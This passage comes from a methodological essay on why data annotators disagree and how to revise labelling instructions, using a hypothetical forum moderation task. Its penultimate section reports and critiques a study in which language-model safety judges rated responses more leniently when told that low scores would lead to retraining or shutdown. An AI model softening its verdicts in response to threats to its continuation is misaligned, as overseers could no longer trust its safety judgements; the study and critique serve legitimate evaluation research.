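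The researchers attribute the first figure to indirect and ironic political comments, which can sound like either a statement of fact or a criticism. But negative and neutral were also by far the most common labels, with 1,445 and 1,489 tweets in the final dataset, compared with 520 for positive. If annotators mixed up labels in proportion to how common they were, they would confuse negative with neutral about 2.8 times as often as positive with neutral. The actual ratio was 3.4, so most of the gap between the two counts may come from label frequency.

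Knowing which two labels annotators confuse helps locate a problem but doesn't explain it. These annotators already had a rule for separating neutral from negative, which was to label factual statements about bad events neutral and explicit criticism negative. The rule may have been hard to apply to irony, or annotators may have stopped applying it carefully.

### Whether the same people take the same side

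The moderators can calculate how often each pair of annotators agrees and look for groups whose members agree with one another much more than with everyone else. Kairam and Heer (*Parting Crowds*, 2016) automated this for crowdworkers who had marked entities in Wikipedia articles and tweets. They found groups with different but valid interpretations of the task. Experts' labels did not fall within a single group in either dataset, so keeping only the group closest to the experts would not have reproduced their labels.

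A clustering program can find groups even in random answers, so the moderators should form the groups using half of the comments and check whether the people in each group still agree with each other on the other half.

### Whether people repeat their answers

Having the same annotators label the same items again helps to separate settled interpretations from slips and indecision. An annotator with a settled interpretation will nearly always repeat their label, while one who flags a comment at random 60% of the time will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

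Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same labels when they repeat a task. Harvey and colleagues cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a test. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said of checking one's own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done." There is also no agreed interval between the first and second labeling. Annotators may remember their answers if the interval is too short, and their understanding of the task may have changed if it is too long.

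Harvey and colleagues recommend repeat labelling to tell unclear instructions from subjectivity, but it is better at separating both from random error. An annotator who has settled on one reading of an unclear rule will repeat her labels as reliably as one who has strong views about insults, so the moderators need another test to tell the two causes apart.

### Where unsure answers and comments cluster

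Harvey and colleagues also recommend an option for items that nobody could label, which helps to separate faulty items from faulty instructions. The forum's "I can't decide" button does this if annotators also choose a reason. The moderators should compare how often annotators press the button for each kind of comment, not only overall. If annotators press it for 2% of all comments but 30% of adverts, they are having trouble with adverts in particular.

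Each cause should produce a different combination of evidence:

| Cause | Same people on the same side? | Do people repeat their answers? | Unsure answers and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | No, unless one person makes most of the errors | Usually not on the affected comments | Few |
| Hard item | Perhaps, if some annotators are more skilled | Often not | Some, on scattered comments |
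| Item with two readings | Not across different comments | Yes, if each person sees only one reading | More from people who see both |
| Unclear instructions | Yes, on comments of one kind | Yes, if each person has settled on a reading | Questions about the rule |
| Missing category | Usually not | Often not | Many, saying that no label fits |
| Different values or knowledge | Yes, often on several kinds of comment | Yes | Few about values, more about unfamiliar words |

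These are expectations and not findings, and one comment can have several causes.

### Two patterns in one dataset

Suppose ten annotators label 400 comments in a pilot and label them all again three weeks later. They can flag a comment, pass it or press "I can't decide". A moderator then sorts the comments by kind:

| | 330 ordinary comments | 40 comments quoting an insult to condemn it | 30 spam comments |
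|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answers (flag, pass, can't decide) | Unanimous, or one dissenter | 6, 4, 0 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Entropy | About 0.2 bits | 0.97 bits | 1.57 bits |
| Agreement between annotators | 90% | 47% | 27% |
| Same people on the same side | No | Always | No |
| Annotators who repeat their answer | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| "Neither answer fits" as the reason | Almost never | Never | 70 of 90 unsure answers |

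If the moderators dropped the unsure answers, a typical spam comment would have three flags and four passes, with an entropy of 0.99 bits. It would then look almost the same as a quoted insult.

The average agreement on quoted insults is also misleading, because it would be 47% whether the same six people flagged every comment or different people flagged each one. A six-to-four split contains 15 pairs who both flagged the comment and six pairs who both passed it, so 21 of the 45 pairs agree. Looking at each pair separately shows that two annotators from the same camp agree on all 40 comments and two from opposite camps agree on none. If six of the ten annotators were chosen at random to flag each comment, the chance that the same six would flag two given comments would be 1 in 210.

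This suggests a gap in the rule. Six annotators may believe that it forbids demeaning words wherever they appear, while the other four believe that it forbids demeaning someone, which a person who condemns an insult isn't doing. But the same two camps could form for other reasons:

| Other explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Six people react to the insulting word and don't read on | Ask whom the author is criticising | They name the target of the quoted insult |
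| Six people are stricter in general | Compare flag rates on other doubtful comments | They flag more of those too |
| The two camps had different training or instructions | Find out what each person saw | The camps match the versions |
| Six people think nobody should repeat an insult | Tell them that the rule allows such quotations | They continue to flag them |

The most informative check is to show a randomly chosen half of each camp an added sentence, such as "A comment that quotes an insult in order to criticise it does not break the rule", and give everyone new comments. If the three flaggers who see the sentence stop flagging and the other three continue, the sentence probably caused the change. But if three of the six were going to stop anyway, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they would be exactly those three, so the moderators should repeat the test with more people.

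Even then, they wouldn't know why the six originally flagged the comments. An annotator who objects to repeating insults may still pass comments that do so if explicitly told to. For a filter that enforces the written rule, it is enough that adding a sentence to the instructions makes the labels consistent.

On the spam comments, by contrast, annotators don't form stable groups, often change their answers and mostly say that neither label fits. Some may flag an advert because they think the forum should remove it, while others may pass it because it demeans nobody. They are probably not being careless, since they agree on 90% of ordinary comments. If the adverts were hard to understand, perhaps because they were in another language, annotators would more often choose "I don't know a word, name or reference in this comment."

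The moderators could end the disagreement without a new label by telling everyone to pass adverts. A category is missing only if they want to treat spam differently from the other two kinds of comment, for example by deleting it without recording an offence against the author. To test a new label, they could offer "advert or spam" to a random half of the annotators. If most people use it for adverts and almost nobody uses it for anything else, the original labels were missing a category. If people also use it for hard-to-label comments that advertise nothing, they are treating it as another unsure option.

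Annotators don't always disagree when no label fits. Jiang and de Marneffe describe a pair in which the first item is the fragment "profit rather" and the second says that profits have not been good. The fragment is too incomplete to judge, yet 90 of 100 people chose the label for "neither". Annotators were more divided over the pair "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", with 59 choosing "neither" and 40 choosing "contradiction". Questions are not true or false, so the usual definitions of the labels don't apply to them.

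If the forum's annotators all passed adverts by default, agreement would be high and the moderators wouldn't notice the gap. So the moderators should read a random sample of comments with unanimous labels as well as the disputed ones. They should also check whether both patterns hold in new comments, because they chose the two groups of comments after seeing the answers.

### How often researchers find each cause

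The share of disagreement that researchers attribute to error depends heavily on which labels they compare. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied names in text that annotators had labelled as people, places, organisations or miscellaneous. A computational linguist who spoke the language judged the cause of each disagreement.

| | English | Danish | Bavarian |
|---|---|---|---|
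| Disagreements examined | 200 | 118 | 64 |
| Annotator error | 10.5% | 41.5% | 67.2% |
| Different guidelines | 80.0% | 52.5% | 17.2% |
| Ambiguous text | 9.5% | 6.0% | 15.6% |

These differences probably have little to do with the languages. For English and Danish, the researchers compared published versions of the same dataset, whose editors had followed different guidelines. For Bavarian, they compared two annotators' labels before anyone had reconciled them, which is closer to the forum's situation.

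What counts as an annotator error, rather than another cause of disagreement, also varies. When a sentence treated the supermarket Edeka as a destination, one Bavarian annotator could label it a place and the other an organisation. Peng and colleagues counted this as an error under the Bavarian guidelines but say the same disagreement would be a guideline difference in English. They also counted gaps in knowledge as errors, such as not recognising Feucht as a small Bavarian town. Two people who judged the causes of disagreement in 50 English cases reached a kappa of only 0.62. They found it hardest to tell whether an annotator lacked knowledge or the text lacked context.

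Some disagreements disappear when annotators look at each other's answers. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators identified the main toxic implication of each Reddit comment and answered detailed questions about it. For a comment about an earthquake in Turkey, one annotator described harm to Muslim Turks and another described bad behaviour by the president. The comment contained both implications, so the annotators had chosen different parts of it and did not contradict each other.

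The three annotators reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments. They had all given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that they considered valid.

The 47 comments, drawn from a set of 499, are a favourable sample because the annotators had agreed about the first four questions on all of them. The annotators also judged their own disagreements, so they may have been generous to one another. Still, the result suggests that the moderators should ask whether both annotators would accept both answers before looking for a deeper cause.

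Comparing two separate groups of people is also useful. Li, Good and Su (2015), in *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, had ten crowdworkers judge whether each of 60 sentences linked a drug and a disease. Three experts had already labelled the same sentences. On the 20 sentences where all three experts had agreed, the crowd's combined answer always matched theirs, and average agreement within the crowd was 92%. On the 40 where only two experts had agreed, the crowd's combined answer matched the published one on 23, and average agreement within the crowd fell to 50%.

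Two groups with different training therefore struggled with the same sentences. This makes individual carelessness an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement, but it doesn't separate difficult text from unclear instructions. Li and colleagues found examples of several causes when they read the sentences:

- One sentence linked two treatments together to blood clots, and the guidelines didn't say how to label each treatment separately.
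- Another had the wrong words highlighted, so "cyclooxygenase" appeared as a drug when the drugs were its inhibitors.
- A third said that a class of drugs "has been suggested to contribute" to birth defects. The experts had recorded no link, while the crowd chose a speculative one, which the researchers considered more correct.

They don't report how common each cause was. The forum's moderators could similarly compare their annotators with a second group, such as experienced members. If people in both groups disagree among themselves about the same comments, replacing annotators is unlikely to help.

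Disagreement can also grow during a project even when the items stay much the same. The Setswana annotators' kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Tweet length and the program's confidence that a tweet was in Setswana made almost no difference to agreement. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that fatigue and scheduling matter more than difficult tweets, and note that later batches coincided with tests and deadlines.

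But the timing wasn't assigned at random. The early batches had both higher agreement and shorter gaps, so the gaps may not have caused the decline. A kappa of 0.98 is also high enough that the moderators of a similar project should ask whether people sitting together discussed their answers. Length and language are only rough measures of difficulty, since a short tweet can be ironic and therefore hard to label.

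Abdulmumin and colleagues also checked whether annotators had become careless, by measuring how many times in a row each one gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. If tweets with the final dataset's mix of labels arrived in random order, a careful annotator's average run would be about 1.6. The later runs are only slightly longer, and a batch with more negative tweets could lengthen them even if everyone was careful. Having the annotators relabel some of the late tweets would be a better test. If they were tired the first time, they should agree more the second time.

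### What a lack of five-way splits can show

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) built seven datasets in which five people labelled each item. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, they report that all five gave different answers for only about 1% of items. They infer that their instructions were clear, arguing that people would have diverged at random much more often if unclear guidelines were the main cause of disagreement.

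The inference fails because an instruction with two readings splits annotators into two groups. Suppose half of all annotators read a rule one way, half read it the other way, and all apply their reading perfectly. Five annotators chosen at random will split three to two 62.5% of the time, split four to one 31.25% of the time, and agree 6.25% of the time. They will never give five different answers, even though the instruction is very unclear. The forum's rule on quoted insults would pass the same test.

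Three of the seven tasks also have only two or three labels, so five people can't give five different answers. Ke and colleagues still list 1.1% of items in one of these tasks under "no agreement", which they define elsewhere as having no dominant label. That definition would include a split of two, two and one, so the average of about 1% includes more than just five-way splits.

Five-way splits can be rare even when annotators guess at random. Five annotators choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time, and with only four plausible labels they never would. Rare five-way splits are therefore evidence against random answers only when an item has many plausible labels, as items in some of the other tasks may.

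One of Ke and colleagues' examples looks like a problem with the instructions. Three annotators classified a payment to a tea house as "Food & Dining" and two as "Culture & Leisure". The first category covered beverages, and the second covered leisure venues such as bars and card rooms. They describe the tea house as a business that naturally belongs to both categories. But the guidelines had two overlapping rules and didn't say which took priority, and one more sentence could have settled the disagreement.

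They do have better evidence that they made the instructions clearer. Ten annotators first labelled about 50 items from each dataset, and the researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines before the main work began. To check for remaining gaps, they could compare each annotator's answers across similar items. If the people who put the tea house under dining do the same with bars and cafés, and the others consistently choose leisure, the two groups are probably interpreting the guidelines differently.

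## Revising the instructions and the list of labels

Once the forum's moderators have a likely cause for a disagreement, they can change the instructions, change the labels, or leave the answers as they are:

| Likely cause | Change | Example on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions have a gap | Add a rule or a borderline example | "Pass a comment that quotes an insult in order to criticise it" |
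| No label fits | Add a label | "Advert or spam" |
| One label covers things the forum treats differently | Split the label | Insults to one person and insults to a group |
| An item belongs to two categories | Let annotators choose several labels | An advert that also demeans people |
| The text has two readings, or people's values differ | Keep everyone's answers | "Typical of people from that part of town" |

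Careless errors and hard items need other remedies, such as checks or more skilled annotators.

When annotators can choose several labels, someone who ticks two may mean that both apply, as with the insulting advert, or that either would be reasonable, as in a response set. The instructions have to specify what choosing more than one label means.

Writing the missing rule can also be unexpectedly hard if the moderators never agreed on it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that ambiguous drafting helps lawmakers agree, because each can rely on the meaning they prefer. The moderators may have agreed to ban "demeaning" comments for the same reason. If so, a question about quoted insults will reveal their disagreement, and they will have to settle it before they rewrite the instructions.

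### Looking for gaps before labelling starts

Most projects discover gaps when annotators run into them. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, tried paying workers on Mechanical Turk to look for them first. Their method has three stages:

1. Find. Workers read a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" and search the web for images whose answer is unclear. They give each image a short tag that names the problem, such as "toy dog".
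2. Resolve. The task owner picks some of these images and decides how to label them.
3. Label. Other workers do the real task, with the decided cases added to the instructions.

In the first stage, the researchers found meanings they had not thought of. One worker tagged a picture of a Chihuahua "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term also refers to small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

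The researchers also tested whether workers search for ambiguities better when they can see what others have found. With this help, 14 of 15 submissions were valid, compared with 9 of 15 without it. But workers with the help found only five distinct ambiguities likely to matter in practice, and those without it found four, so the help mostly prevented misunderstandings of the task.

Pradhan and colleagues acted as the task owner to measure the effect on labels. They gave each of three questions two possible intended meanings, which made six tasks. In one task, "dog" included wolves and foxes, as it might for someone building a system to avoid animals. Nine workers labelled each of 40 images in each condition, and a label counted as correct if it matched the intended meaning.

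| What workers saw with the question | Accuracy, average of six tasks | Accuracy when wolves and foxes count as dogs |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Ambiguous images | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| Tags naming the ambiguity | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Both images and tags | 88.6% | 87.0% |

Ambiguous examples helped more than random ones, and naming a category helped at least as much as showing a picture. Workers also applied the decisions to cases they had not seen. In the task with wolves and foxes, workers labelled stuffed toys correctly at least 89% of the time if they had learned that robot dogs did not count, compared with 22% if they had seen random examples or none.

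The forum would probably see smaller gains than these. The researchers chose the intended meanings, the examples and the test images, and many of the test images came from the same kind of search as the examples. The moderators can't expect their examples to match future comments as closely. Still, the method is easy to copy. They could ask ten annotators to find or write comments that the rule doesn't clearly cover, and someone would probably think of quoting an insult. For each case, the moderators should add both a comment and a description of its type, since a single quoted insult might leave annotators unsure whether the quotation marks or the criticism made it acceptable.

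### Working from disagreements

Another approach is to let annotators disagree first and then work through their disagreements. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) designed such a system, Revolt, because even simple concepts can need prohibitively long guidelines and screening out poor workers doesn't fix ambiguous instructions. Workers label the same items, explain their answers where they disagree, read one another's explanations and sort the unresolved items into categories.

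On the forum, two of three annotators might flag a comment because it contains an insult, while the third allows it because the commenter is objecting to the insult. After reading the explanations, the annotators put the comment in the category "quotes an insult". The moderators then make one decision for the whole category. If they later change that decision, they can relabel every comment in the category without hiring annotators.

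The sorting seems essential. According to Pradhan and colleagues, Revolt's developers found that asking for explanations did not by itself make labels more accurate. McDonnell and colleagues got a different result with excerpts from web pages, perhaps because their workers had to justify every rating, not only the disputed ones.

Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018), in *Sprout*, criticise Revolt on two grounds. It is too expensive for large datasets, because workers must explain and categorise every unresolved item, and it doesn't help the task owner write better instructions. They also point out that its evaluation used simulated task owners. Their own system, Sprout, uses disagreements on a small sample to improve the instructions for everything else:

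1. Workers label the sample, and the program picks out items with low agreement.
2. Other workers say whether each of these items could have more than one correct answer under the current instructions.
3. Those who say yes write a rule that would settle it. Those who say no write a test question with an explanation.
4. The program groups the suggestions, and the task owner uses them to revise the instructions.
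5. New workers go through a tutorial and must pass a test before they start.

The third step takes about the same effort whatever workers answer in the second, so they have little reason to lie in the second. Sprout also treats an item as ambiguous if several workers call it clear but give opposite answers. The forum needs that feature because annotators in its pilot disagreed about quoted insults, but both sides were sure and nobody pressed "I can't decide". The task owner makes the final decision, and the program discards the workers' own proposals about which label is right.

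Bragg and colleagues asked 11 students to write instructions for two tasks, with 18 minutes for each. The students used Sprout for one task and a tool in which they sorted the items themselves for the other. Most preferred Sprout, though about half said they would use both tools. One wanted to sort items alone first so that workers' opinions would not influence her idea of the task.

Two experts then rated the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many ambiguities they covered. For recognising cars, both experts gave Sprout's instructions a higher average rating (4.0 against 2.8, and 3.2 against 2.0), but with so few people the difference could be chance (p = 0.11 for each expert). For recognising travel websites, the ratings did not differ. Bragg and colleagues could not measure whether the instructions produced more accurate labels, because each student had a different idea of what counted as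 a car. The study is fair evidence that people like this kind of help, but weak evidence that it improves instructions.

Better instructions may also matter less than the designers of these systems assume. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) had workers rate 135 real Mechanical Turk tasks, which scored an average of 4.1 out of 5 for clarity. They concluded from their experiments that workers cope with flawed instructions better than people commonly believe. However, workers can't report a gap they haven't noticed. For example, someone who thinks the forum's rule obviously covers quotations would rate it as clear.

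### Repairing guidelines with language models

Language models can help find gaps in labeling instructions by labeling far more items than people could read. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with a project that sorts what tutors say to students by teaching strategy. Two experts had written a codebook, which defines the labels and explains how to apply them, and had revised it in weekly meetings for six months. The researchers had six language models label 6,595 utterances using the earliest version. They assumed that where the models disagreed strongly, the codebook might have a gap.

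They compared three ways for experts to help fill these gaps. Experts could edit revisions that a model had drafted, answer a model's questions about the rules, or label the disputed utterances and explain why. In the last two cases, a model turned the experts' input into new instructions. The researchers then had language models apply each codebook and compared the results with labels the experts had agreed on:

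| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts' own, after six months | 57.8% |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

Comparing these hours with months of work leaves out the time that the experts who gave the feedback had already spent learning the task. The scores also measure how well models follow each codebook. Experts who meet every week can settle many questions without writing down the answers, and a model reading their codebook would miss them. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) similarly argues that guidelines are incomplete if new human annotators need training, and that whatever they learn in training belongs in the text.

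The experts' judgement was still necessary. He et al. also tried two automatic methods of improving instructions without any expert labels, and both produced codebooks that did worse than the original. A model can detect that the forum's rule doesn't mention quotations, but it can't determine whether the moderators want to allow them. Comparing models also won't reveal a gap in the instructions if all the models fill it in the same way.

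In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) used existing correct labels to automate the revision of guidelines. A model marked diseases and other terms in 10 medical abstracts. The program found the most common type of mistake, and a model explained it, wrote a general rule with exceptions and added the rule to the guidelines. The process repeated until a revision no longer helped.

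On 100 other documents per dataset, the repairs raised the F1 score by only about 0.01 to 0.03, and the gain was not statistically significant for every model. By comparison, giving a model the original human guidelines instead of none had raised the score by up to 0.27. One new rule reduced a common type of missed disease from seven cases to one in the 10 abstracts, but the revised guidelines also led the model to mark things that weren't diseases. Kim and colleagues note that there is no standard procedure for checking the quality of guidelines, so the only way to find such side effects is to label more items.

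### What a new label costs

Park and colleagues (2024) built DynamicLabels, a tool that lets developers choose from labels that crowdworkers have suggested. In a study with 16 developers, it helped them notice weaknesses in their label sets. Suggestions are easy to collect, but each one the moderators accept has three drawbacks, even though annotators can ignore a label when it doesn't apply.

Splitting a label leaves fewer examples of each new label. In the forum's pilot, 30 of the 400 comments, or 7.5%, were spam. At that rate, the moderators would have to label about 2,700 comments to get 200 examples of spam for training a classifier. If they split spam into two equally common kinds, they would have to label about 5,300 to get 200 of each. Rare labels also make agreement coefficients harder to interpret.

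The instructions also get longer. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. Detail can help. When they added Bluesky's detailed rules and exceptions to the label descriptions they gave language models, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and matched human judgements better. But two models that had to cite the policy each left about half of its 177 rules unused. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that models can reach a different verdict when they judge against a full set of rules than when they take the rules one at a time. Amending the rules reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. People may have similar trouble, though neither experiment tested them.

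Finally, old labels stop matching new ones. How much work this causes depends on the change. Suppose the forum already has 10,000 labelled comments, 3,000 of them flagged:

| Change | Comments to label again |
|---|---|
| Merge two labels | None, because a script can do it |
| Split "breaks the rule" into two labels | The 3,000 flagged comments |
| Add "advert or spam" | All 10,000, because annotators had flagged some adverts and passed others |

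With five annotators per comment at 5 cents each, the last change costs $2,500. The moderators could save most of that by searching for links and prices and relabelling only the comments that contain them, but they should also check a random sample of the rest. If they can't decide whether to split a label, it is safer to collect the finer labels first, since they can merge them later.

### Checking a revision

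The moderators now need to find out whether a revision improved the labels. Agreement rises whenever people follow the same rule, even a bad one, but many projects check only whether agreement went up.

The forum wants to let people quote an insult in order to condemn it. Suppose the moderators collect 100 new comments that quote insults. The author condemns the insult in 80 of them and endorses it in the other 20, as in "My uncle says people like her are worthless, and he's right." As in the pilot, six of ten annotators flag every quotation under the old instructions, while the other four flag only the endorsements. The moderators consider three new rules. For the third, the table assumes that each annotator judges the author's attitude correctly 90% of the time.

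| Rule about quoted insults | Agreement between annotators | Correct labels | Condemnations flagged | Endorsements passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old instructions) | 57% | 52% | 60% | 0% |
| Flag them all | 100% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Pass them all | 100% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Pass them only if the author criticises the insult | 82% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

If annotators flag every quotation, they agree perfectly but mislabel every comment that quotes an insult to condemn it. The best rule has the lowest agreement of the three because annotators have to make a judgement that they sometimes get wrong. The problem would be even harder to notice in the full pilot. If annotators flagged all 40 of its quoted insults, agreement across the 400 comments would rise from 81% to 86%, and a moderator might take that as a modest success.

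Pradhan and colleagues saw the same thing with real workers. The label "dog" was supposed to include wolves and foxes, but workers who saw random examples answered "no" for these animals about 85% of the time. Because most workers made the same mistake, a majority vote among nine people did not help.

The moderators therefore need a standard that doesn't depend on the annotators' answers. Two of them could decide independently whether each new comment should stay up, before seeing any of the annotators' labels. If they disagree, the rule needs more work before annotators can apply it. Their decisions would serve as an answer key, which may also contain mistakes. Partly for this reason, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reading the cases where labels and answer key differ.

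The comments have to be new for two reasons. The moderators wrote the rule to fit the old ones, so it will do well on them. They also picked the old comments because people disagreed, and some of that disagreement was chance. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of flagging a comment. About one such comment in ten will split ten annotators five to five, so that only 44% of pairs of annotators agree. If ten more people label those same comments, about 58% of pairs will agree on average, even though the instructions haven't changed.

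To compare the instructions fairly, the moderators should randomly assign new annotators to the old or the new version and have both groups label the same comments. If they only compared this month's labels with last month's, any difference could be due to practice, tiredness or a change of staff.

As in the test of purpose statements, more comments per person won't make up for too few people. If 40% of annotators read the old instructions as intended and the moderators hope for 90% with the new ones, the same formula gives:

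annotators per group = 7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.40)² ≈ 10

The formula is unreliable for such small groups, so 20 would be safer. To detect a smaller improvement, from 40% to 60%, the moderators would need nearly 100.

The test should include ordinary comments as well as quotations, because annotators can apply a new rule too broadly. After reading that quotations may be acceptable, they might start approving "As everyone knows, people like her are worthless", which quotes nobody. If the new instructions improve the labels on quotations but cause more errors on other comments, the moderators can narrow the rule and test it again on another set of new comments.

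### Whether to remove the disagreement

All of these repairs assume that there is an intended label that annotators should arrive at. Fleisig and colleagues contrast this long-standing view with "perspectivist" research, which treats differences between annotators as information worth keeping. They sympathize more with the second view but describe problems with both.

The case for one intended label is strongest when someone has the authority to set a standard and the system must take a single action. The forum's filter, for example, has to either hide a comment or show it. If annotators disagree about quoted insults because the rule doesn't mention them, their disagreement mostly reflects the gap in the rule, not different views about insults. Preserving that disagreement would teach the classifier to be uncertain about a question the moderators can answer in one sentence. It would also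 be unfair to users, who couldn't predict what the forum allows. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* suggests a similar test for the written principles that developers use to train AI systems.

The other side's strongest argument concerns disagreements that remain when everyone understands the task. Reasonable people may still differ over whether a remark is contemptuous, and there may be no true label for the majority to find. Fleisig and colleagues argue that researchers also confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but she may belong to the group a comment is about and recognise an insult that others miss. In that case, the average answer is the prejudiced one,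 and a rule that makes her agree with it makes the labels worse.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related worry about a judge who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Doing so assumes there is one correct answer, whereas a judge would normally compare several plausible definitions and explain the choice. A single label likewise does not record the readings it excludes.

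Projects that keep the variation can't screen out careless annotators by removing everyone who differs from the majority, so Fleisig and colleagues suggest using clear-cut items and repeat labelling. They add that most perspectivist research still scores its models against majority labels, which defeats much of the purpose of keeping the variation. The forum also still has to decide what to do with a comment once it has a distribution of opinions.

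Specifying in advance which disagreements are acceptable resolves part of the dispute. In Fleisig and colleagues' example, people may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The moderators could similarly accept either answer for "Typical of people from that part of town" and treat a pass for "People like her are worthless" as an error.

The choice of whether to preserve disagreement has to be made before the labels are collected, because publishing every annotator's answer can't recover disagreement that the instructions have already removed. For example, if a rule requires ten annotators to flag every quotation, all ten will do so, and nobody who downloads the data can tell that four of them would otherwise have left those comments unflagged.

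If the forum wants both a consistent filter and a picture of what its members think, it therefore needs two sets of labels, one that applies the written rule and one that records members' opinions. If most members want to allow quotations that condemn an insult, but many of the people the insult targets would rather not see it at all, collecting more labels won't settle whose view should count for more. The moderators have to decide that, and Fleisig and colleagues ask that they do so openly instead of leaving it to a majority vote.

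## When the annotator is a language model

The forum's moderators could have a language model label comments, which would cost far less than paying five people to label each one. A model doesn't get tired or hurry to raise its hourly pay. But it is given the same instructions as a person, so its labels may also depend on the question's wording, the stated purpose and the answer options.

### A notice about consequences

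In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that judge text give different verdicts when told what the verdicts will lead to. They used a fixed set of 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and one general-quality benchmark, MT-Bench. The set included safe responses, borderline ones (subtly harmful or misleading), overtly harmful ones, and refusals.

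Three models rated each of 1,520 responses "safe" or "unsafe" under four sets of standing instructions. The baseline was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the other three added a short notice that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be shut down permanently, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. This produced 18,240 verdicts.

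The result the paper highlights is for borderline HarmBench responses. With the deployment notice, one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, or 9.8 percentage points. The typical change was much smaller. The paper's detailed results for the two safety benchmarks give these figures:

| | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in "unsafe" verdicts, all responses | −2.7 points | −0.5 points |
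| Average change, borderline responses | −5.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Comparisons with fewer "unsafe" verdicts | 30 | 16 |
| Comparisons with no change | 3 | 7 |
| Comparisons with more "unsafe" verdicts | 3 | 13 |

Gupta and colleagues count 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient and calculate that this would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The detailed results contain only 56 lenient comparisons, and 10 of those show no change. Six of the ten come from a judge that labeled none of the refusals in these two benchmarks unsafe under any instructions, so its rate could not fall.

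Without the ties, "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 of 62 comparisons, which would still be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but each baseline is used in three comparisons and all three judges rated the same responses. When the results are averaged over the three notices, "unsafe" verdicts fell in 17 of 24 cases, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2. A split at least this uneven toward leniency would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, and even this figure overstates the evidence because the judges still share responses. There is fairly good evidence of leniency on HarmBench and little on WildGuard. On MT-Bench, all three judges called refusals unsafe more often after every notice.

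It is also unclear whether the stated consequences caused the change. The notices began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and mentioned safety monitoring, an audit or an evaluation, while the baseline had no extra text. If the consequences had caused the change, the judge should have become stricter when high scores led to wide deployment, but the deployment notice lowered "unsafe" verdicts about as much as the others did. A neutral notice of the same length would have helped to separate the effect of the consequences from the effect of the other added text.

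One of the judges writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched this text for signs that the judge had considered the consequences, found none in 4,560 verdicts, and concluded that reading a model's reasoning can't reveal the bias. But their search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Some of these words should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so finding no matches is a reason to check that the search worked.

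The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All three date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind current models. Gupta and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer judges. The forum would have to test the model it plans to use.

### Offering models an unsure option

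Language models often make little use of an unsure option that people use. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and nine models to rate answers to medical questions as "correct" or "incorrect", or to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers.

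The two models that agreed most with the physicians never abstained. The two smallest models abstained most, on 4% and 6% of answers, but they agreed least with the physicians, and their use of the option was only weakly related to difficulty. The instructions told each model to act as an expert medical evaluator, which may have made it less likely to report a lack of expertise. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), three models classifying material from software projects chose "unclear" 9%, 2% and 1% of the time, and almost never for the items that the answer key marked as unclear.

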